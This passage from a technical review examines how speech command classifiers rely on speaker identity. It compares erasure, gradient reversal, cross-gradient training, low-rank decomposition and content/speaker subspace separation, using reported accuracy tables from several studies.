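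Erasure can also remove information about the word, especially if the speaker centroids come from unbalanced clips or if the erasure removes nearly all the speaker information, as in Naowarat and colleagues' tests on HuBERT.

Erasure may also leave some speaker information in the vectors. Liu and colleagues found speaker directions using speech from 251 people, then removed 57 of those directions from the vectors of 40 other people. A speaker probe's error rate rose to 65.52 per cent, compared with 82.30 per cent when the directions came from the same 40 people. A command classifier whose answers didn't change after such a removal might still be using the remaining speaker information.

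The removal slightly improved the vectors for comparing speech sounds. Liu and colleagues tested whether a short sequence such as "aba" was closer to another speaker's "aba" than to "apa", and the error rate fell from 4.11 to 3.80 per cent. Subtracting each recording's average vector did almost as well, at 4.03 per cent, and hid the speaker slightly better. Subtracting the average wouldn't work for a command classifier that averages its vectors over time, because every clip's average would be zero.

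Studies often judge speaker removal by how much speaker information is left. *Eta-WavLM* (2025) uses a linear equation to remove speaker identity from WavLM's vectors, then checks the result with a speaker classifier and UMAP plots. Neither check tests whether a command classifier had used that information.

*Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Model Based on Interpretability* removes speaker information by adding noise to HuBERT's vectors, with more noise in the entries that contribute most to identifying the speaker. At the strongest setting, its estimate of the remaining speaker information fell from 18.65 per cent to zero, while the loss in a transcription test rose by 5.1 per cent. A weaker setting left 2.21 per cent and raised the loss by 0.9 per cent. However, the estimate comes from a speaker classifier that also receives vectors from a speaker recognition network. If those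 vectors are easier to use, the classifier may not use speaker information still in HuBERT's vectors, which would make the estimate too low.

### Gradient reversal as a remedy

Herron and colleagues used gradient reversal to keep their trait probes from identifying speakers. Engineers can also use it while training a command classifier, so that the network learns to recognize words from features that make the speaker harder to identify. If accuracy on new speakers improves, the classifier's dependence on familiar voices may have caused some of its errors.

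Shankar and colleagues point out that a network can meet this training objective and still fail on new speakers. Suppose its early layers apply speaker-specific rules, and its last hidden layer holds only the result, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If every speaker in the training data said "yes" and "no" equally often, a speaker classifier can't beat chance on this layer, so gradient reversal doesn't remove the speaker-specific rules.

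Tests on a finished network can miss the same problem. On the training speakers, a speaker probe at the last layer would fail, and erasing speaker directions there would have no effect. Erasing them from an earlier layer might expose the speaker-specific rules. Converting a training speaker's clips to an unfamiliar voice might also expose them, because the network would have no rule for that voice.

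When speakers and words are correlated, gradient reversal can also make the words harder to recognise. In the 18-and-2 table, the word alone is usually enough to identify the speaker, so the reversed gradient would push the network to remove information about the word. A separate speaker classifier for each command avoids this, because within one command the word gives no further information about the speaker.

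Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026), in *Assessing the impact of speaker identity in speech spoofing detection*, compare fake-speech detectors trained to deliberately keep speaker information with detectors trained to remove it through gradient reversal. For command classifiers, the same comparison could help show whether speaker information helps the network interpret vowels or mainly causes errors.

### Cross-gradient training on Speech Commands

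Shankar and colleagues developed cross-gradient training as an alternative that doesn't require removing the speaker. It trains a command classifier and a speaker classifier side by side, and makes two altered copies of each recording x:

x₁ = x + ε∇J(speaker)

x₂ = x + ε∇J(command)

J is a classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier assigns the correct answer a low probability. The first copy is therefore harder for the speaker classifier, and the second is harder for the command classifier. The step size ε keeps both changes small.

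The command classifier trains on x and x₁ with the same word label, so it learns to give the same answer when the speaker information changes. The speaker classifier trains on x and x₂ with the same speaker label, which should make it less sensitive to the word. Its gradient determines how x₁ differs from x, so if it were sensitive to the word, x₁ could become a different word. The command classifier also receives features from the speaker network, so it can still use the voice to interpret the sounds.

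The experiment used 12 command classes from the first version of Speech Commands, with 1,888 speakers. Shankar and colleagues set aside 20 per cent of the speakers for testing and another 20 per cent for validation. In the main comparison, they trained a small convolutional network on 100 of the remaining speakers. They later varied this number and kept the test data fixed. They also tested gradient reversal, and a method that trains the command classifier on x₂ without using any speaker labels. These are the accuracies on new speakers, in per cent:

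| Training speakers | Ordinary training | Gradient reversal | Training on x₂ | Cross-gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.2 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| 100 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| 200 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| 1,000 | 88.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 | 87.9 |

Cross-gradient training helped most with 40 speakers. With 1,000, it was 0.4 points worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. With up to 200 speakers, it beat training on x₂ by 0.8 to 0.9 points, which suggests that changes aimed at the speaker are slightly more useful than changes aimed only at the command. Increasing the number of speakers from 40 to 100 helped much more, raising the accuracy of ordinary training by 10.4 points, although some of that gain must come from having more clips.

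Gradient reversal did worse than ordinary training with 100 and 1,000 speakers. Shankar and colleagues found it unstable and difficult to tune, so the ordinary classifier could still have relied on harmful speaker-specific rules that gradient reversal failed to remove.

Cross-gradient training also depends on having a suitable range of training voices. Shankar and colleagues tested the method on rotated digits, training on five angles and testing on a sixth. It had or tied for the highest accuracy at the four middle angles, but training on x₂ did better at both extremes. By analogy, a command classifier trained only on adults might gain little on children's voices, though it is unclear how far a result for a single angle applies to something as complex as a voice.

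Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, changed only the output layer. During training, each speaker's output weights combine shared weights with a small speaker-specific adjustment. The method also trains the shared weights to recognise the commands without the adjustments, and keeps only the shared weights after training.

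On Speech Commands, this method reached 73.7 per cent with 50 training speakers, compared with 73.3 per cent for cross-gradient training and 72.6 per cent for ordinary training. With 1,000 speakers, the figures were 91.3, 91.2 and 90.8 per cent. Ordinary training on 100 speakers scored 80.0 per cent, up from 72.6 in the 2018 study, which is a bigger difference than any of the special methods made. Piratla and colleagues had added a normalisation step that helped every method, but they also divided the speakers differently, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

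They also raise a more basic objection to removing speaker information. In their mathematical example, every feature varies more for some speakers than for others, so even a feature that reliably identifies the word gives some clue to the speaker. Removing every such clue would therefore also remove the information that identifies the word. In a later thesis, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2023) described the general problem of making models work on new groups of data as "far from solved".

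### Separating content from speaker

More recently, researchers have tried to put speaker and text information in separate parts of a vector. Cox and Barker (2026), in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, synthesized speech in which each of 32 voices says each of 256 texts, so speaker and text are independent. They ran these recordings through a frozen pre-trained speech model and averaged the last layer's vectors over time, which gives 768 numbers per recording.

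A small network then transforms each vector and splits it into a content part and a speaker part of 384 numbers each. Training pulls together the content parts of recordings with the same text, and the speaker parts of recordings with the same voice. A penalty discourages overlap between the content and speaker parts.

To test the separation, Cox and Barker trained a linear classifier on each part, using real recordings from Speech Commands. The task had 12 classes, including one for unknown words and one for non-speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

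| Pre-trained model | Before separation | Content part | Speaker part |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 81.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 |
| HuBERT | 95.7 | 89.7 | 85.1 |
| WavLM | 96.9 | 93.0 | 84.9 |

The content part lost some information about the words, and the speaker part kept a surprising amount. With WavLM, the error rate rose from 3.1 to 7.0 per cent for the content part and to 15.1 per cent for the speaker part.

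The method separated speakers better than it separated commands. Cox and Barker tested this on pairs of recordings from a different corpus, using the similarity of their vectors to judge whether the same person was speaking. They report the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so chance is 50 per cent. WavLM's error rate was 38.7 per cent before separation, 24.7 per cent for the speaker part and 42.5 per cent for the content part.

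Cox and Barker offer two explanations for the speaker part's high accuracy on commands. The task may require only limited information about content, or a substantial amount of content may have leaked into the speaker part. Both could be true. Knowing roughly which vowel a word contains and whether it ends in a hiss might be enough to tell "yes" from "no", but not "three" from "tree". Testing the speaker part on similar-sounding words would show how detailed its information about content is.

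Training the speaker and content parts together seems to have left more information about the words in the speaker part, despite the penalty for overlap. When Cox and Barker trained WavLM's speaker part alone, its accuracy on commands was 81.5 per cent, compared with 84.9 when they trained both parts together. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The length of the training recordings may have contributed. The average vector for a whole sentence mixes many sounds, so two sentences in the same voice may have fairly similar averages. The average for a one-second command depends much more on its few sounds. A speaker part that learned to ignore differences between sentences might therefore still respond to differences between single words. Cox and Barker similarly suggest that the content part was less accurate because matching whole sentences may not preserve the information needed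 to recognise individual words.

None of these results shows that a command classifier depends on the voice, because Cox and Barker trained a new classifier for each part. To test for dependence, one could train a single classifier on both parts together, freeze it, and swap the speaker parts of two people's "yes" clips. If the answer changed, the classifier would be using something in the speaker part. That part also contains information about the word, so one should also swap the speaker parts of two "yes" clips from the same person, to measure how much the answers change when the voice stays the same.
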